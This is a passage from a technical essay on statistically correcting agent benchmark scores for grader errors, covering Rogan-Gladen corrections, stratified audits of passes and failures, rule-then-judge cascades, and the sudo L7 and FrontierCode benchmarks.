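One advantage of the older Rogan-Gladen correction is that the labelled sample can contain a different share of successes from the test. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share in the labelled sample from 30% to 70% while the share in the test stayed at about 51%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate was off by less than 0.7 points on average, whereas the study's own calibration method was off by up to 14. Prediction-powered inference also needs a labelled sample that resembles the test.

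Researchers are now extending these methods to other uses of model judges. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) adapts nine common significance tests and provides software that does not report a result from fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo also warns against testing raw judge scores just because the judge agrees well with people. In simulations with numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect" by many common measures, presumably because the judge's scores had little random noise to obscure a small, consistent bias. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

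### Checking passes as well as failures

Auditing only the failures can only raise a score, because the only possible corrections are from fail to pass, and auditing only the passes can only lower it.

Suppose the rules pass 100 of 500 attempts, and experts reread a random sample of 30 passes and 120 failures. They confirm 25 of the 30 passes and find that 20 of the 120 failures were correct. Scaled up to all 500 attempts, these results imply about 83 genuine passes and 67 wrongly failed attempts.

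| What the experts reread | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| Failures only | (100 + 67) / 500 = 33% |
| Passes only | 83 / 500 = 17% |
| Both | (83 + 67) / 500 = 30% |

Gan and colleagues reread only failures, whereas the maintainers in METR's study mainly reviewed passes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, another audit of failures, found that the grader had rejected correct work in 16 of its 150 cases and that broken tasks had caused another seven.

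*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) checked the grading of OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks. Its annotators reread every pass and found no false acceptances. They also reread the failures and agreed that 34 were successes, so raising the score is well justified in this case.

A sampling plan that covers both kinds of error could work like this:

1. Run the cheap grader on every attempt and store its verdicts.
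2. Sort the attempts by agent, then by verdict.
3. Draw a random sample from each group.
4. Have two experts label each sampled attempt without seeing the grader's verdict, and a third settle disagreements.
5. Multiply each group's share of correct attempts by the group's share of all attempts, and add the results for each agent.

In the example, this gives 0.2 × 25/30 + 0.8 × 20/120 = 30%. The margin is 5.0 points for the score on those 500 attempts, and 6.4 points if the score is meant to represent similar tasks in general. About four-fifths of the sampling variance behind the 5.0-point margin comes from the failures, because there are so many of them. An auditor who has time to add a few more labels should therefore label mostly failures, while still labelling enough passes to reveal a serious problem.

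A second cheap grader can show where errors are likely. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) compared an original grading script with a repaired one on a data-engineering benchmark. It drew 20 of its 50 manual checks from cases where the scripts disagreed and 15 from each of the two groups where they agreed. *MemGuard* (2026) audited a verifier that can also return "uncertain", and put those cases in a separate group. Oversampling disputed cases makes the weighting in step 5 essential, because they are a much larger share of the sample than of the benchmark.

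### When a correction makes things worse

Suppose a terse agent truly succeeds on 50% of tasks and a wordy one on 60%. The grader never passes faulty work, but it more often misses correct answers in long replies, so its sensitivity is 0.95 for the terse agent and 0.70 for the wordy one.

| Agent | True rate | Recorded | Corrected with the average sensitivity (0.825) | Corrected with its own sensitivity |
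|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 50% | 47.5% | 57.6% | 50% |
| Wordy | 60% | 42% | 50.9% | 60% |

The recorded scores rank the two agents in the wrong order. Correcting both scores with the average sensitivity keeps that order and widens the gap from 5.5 points to 6.7. Recovering the true scores requires correcting each agent's score with that agent's own error rates.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure with real models, on exam questions rather than agent tasks. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity plus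 specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true gap. When a judge is this poor, the sensible response is to use a better judge or collect more expert labels.

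Testing whether a grader's error rates differ between two agents helps, but finding no clear difference doesn't make it safe to correct both scores with the same rates. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference between the error rates for the two models, yet correcting with shared rates turned a true gap of +0.3 points into −8.9, with an interval that excluded zero. Labelling each agent separately is safer but expensive. At the $40 a review used in the earlier cost example, 150 labels for each of 16 agents would cost $96,000.

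Correcting a score using too few labels can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a set of film recommendations, with specificity estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. A corrected rate is negative whenever the recorded pass rate is lower than the estimated rate of false acceptance. For example, a grader with an estimated specificity of 0.90 would be expected to pass 10% of answers even if all of them were wrong, so a recorded pass rate of 5% gives a negative corrected rate.

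A correction based on labels from one kind of work may also be wrong for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments. It measured the classifier's errors on pairs that included AI reviewers, then applied the same correction to pairs of human reviewers. The paper acknowledges that it didn't test whether the correction holds for human pairs.

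Finally, every correction estimates the score that the expert labels would give, and those labels contain mistakes too. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 of the apparently clearest successes in the data that Lù and colleagues collected, and the expert rejected eight. In one, the task was to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent had chosen a phone screenshot. If the same share of all the labelled successes were wrong, and the experts had not wrongly failed any attempts, the corrected score of 30% would fall to about 22%. One reviewer and 30 cases are too few to establish that figure, but the possible error is as large as many of the gaps between agents.

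### Rules first, then a lenient judge

Combining graders that fail in different ways can leave fewer errors to correct in the score. Zheng and Hsu applied a strict rule first, then sent every answer it failed to a more lenient model judge. The judge recovered eight of the ten correct answers that the rule had rejected, raising sensitivity from 86% to 97%. Neither the rule nor the judge passed any of the 81 wrong answers, but that result is consistent with a true false-acceptance rate of up to nearly 4%.

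They added a third layer in which a person read an excerpt of at most 100 characters. Verdicts based on the excerpt matched those based on the full transcript in 136 of 153 cases, so excerpts are useful for choosing which attempts to read in full but too unreliable for grading them.

This order works well when the rule rarely passes bad work, because nobody rechecks what it passes. The rules in the study by Lù and colleagues would be a poor first stage, since about one in six of their passes was wrong.

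A lenient second stage can also make the score less accurate when the agent is weak. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts are correct, and the rule passes 86 of them and no faulty ones. The judge then receives the remaining 14 correct attempts and all 900 faulty ones. If it passes 11 of the correct attempts and 5% of the faulty ones, or 45, the score rises from 8.6% to 14.2%, which is further from the true rate of 10%.

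### Test results as evidence

In a rule-first cascade, a passed test is final. In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) use test results only as evidence for a judge. Their benchmark, from the data company Surge AI, has 60 tasks written by senior software engineers, with deliberately incomplete requests such as "Make this faster".

For 44 of the tasks, a program runs fixed checks, usually the project's own tests. A model judge, GPT-6 Sol, receives their output along with the agent's changes, the full transcript and notes from the task's author. It can run the code itself, and it marks each criterion on a hidden rubric as pass, partial or fail. The judge isn't given the severity of each criterion. A separate step applies the severities, and an attempt passes only if it fully meets every criterion in the top two severity levels.

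Over half of those decisive criteria concern something other than whether the code works. In one task, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, and all 267 of its tests passed. A grader that relied on those tests would have passed the work, but the app already had this feature, so the agent had given the project a second system to maintain.

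By November 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts. The strict pass rule makes this figure sensitive to small grading errors. Tasks have about six decisive criteria on average. If the judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each criterion that an attempt met, a flawless attempt at a task with six criteria would pass only about 74% of the time.

The evidence on the judge's accuracy is indirect because GPT-6 Sol was not one of the three models compared with an engineer. Each of those models agreed with the engineer on 85–86% of 293 criteria, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85%. Where the three models were unanimous, both engineers saw that verdict before giving their own, which could have raised all of these figures.

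### FrontierCode

FrontierCode combines more kinds of grader than sudo L7 and tests whether a project's maintainers would merge the agent's patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

| What the grader checks | How |
|---|---|
| The patch works | Hidden tests |
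| It builds and follows the project's formatting | The project's own commands |
| The agent's new tests detect the original problem | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a model's check |
| A valid solution with different names still passes | A model adapts the tests to the patch, then they run as usual |
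| The code is readable and suits the project | A model judges it against a written criterion |

Some of these checks have obvious gaps. A new test may fail on the old code just because it calls a function that didn't exist yet, which is weak evidence that the test is good. A model that adapts tests to a patch could also loosen them by mistake.

Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, and a patch that misses any of them scores zero. One task was to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but the patch missed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Rejecting the patch would be a false rejection on a benchmark that measured only behaviour, but the maintainers meant to catch this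 kind of fault.

The authors tested whether each grader would pass a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, and whether it would fail a valid solution unlike the reference. They also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out sensibly.

Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode, reports a false-acceptance rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. However, the same announcement gives 81% as the reduction in all misclassifications compared with "other leading benchmarks", which is a different claim. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this means outsiders can't check the verdicts.

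Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced larger tasks from a wider range of projects, with 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a bug report names one faulty piece of code and a related piece has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

That resembles the unstated requirements that OpenAI counted as faults in SWE-bench Verified. The difference is whether a competent programmer could work out the requirement from the project, as with a repeated bug, or would have to guess it, as with the name of a function that doesn't exist yet. When a requirement falls between these cases, the score depends on the maintainer's judgement.

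Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own models. It promoted one of these models, SWE-2, with a FrontierCode score in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). The published results don't obviously favour that model. SWE-2 ranked third of eight on version 1.1, with 50.0%, but sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 led both with 54.6% and 45.5%. SWE-2 also doesn't appear to have been tuned narrowly to version 1.1, since it led Kimi K3, the model Cognition built it from, by 5.8 points on that version and 6.2 on version 2.0. The claim about false acceptances is harder to assess, and would be much stronger if maintainers with no tie to Cognition reread a sample of both passes and failures.
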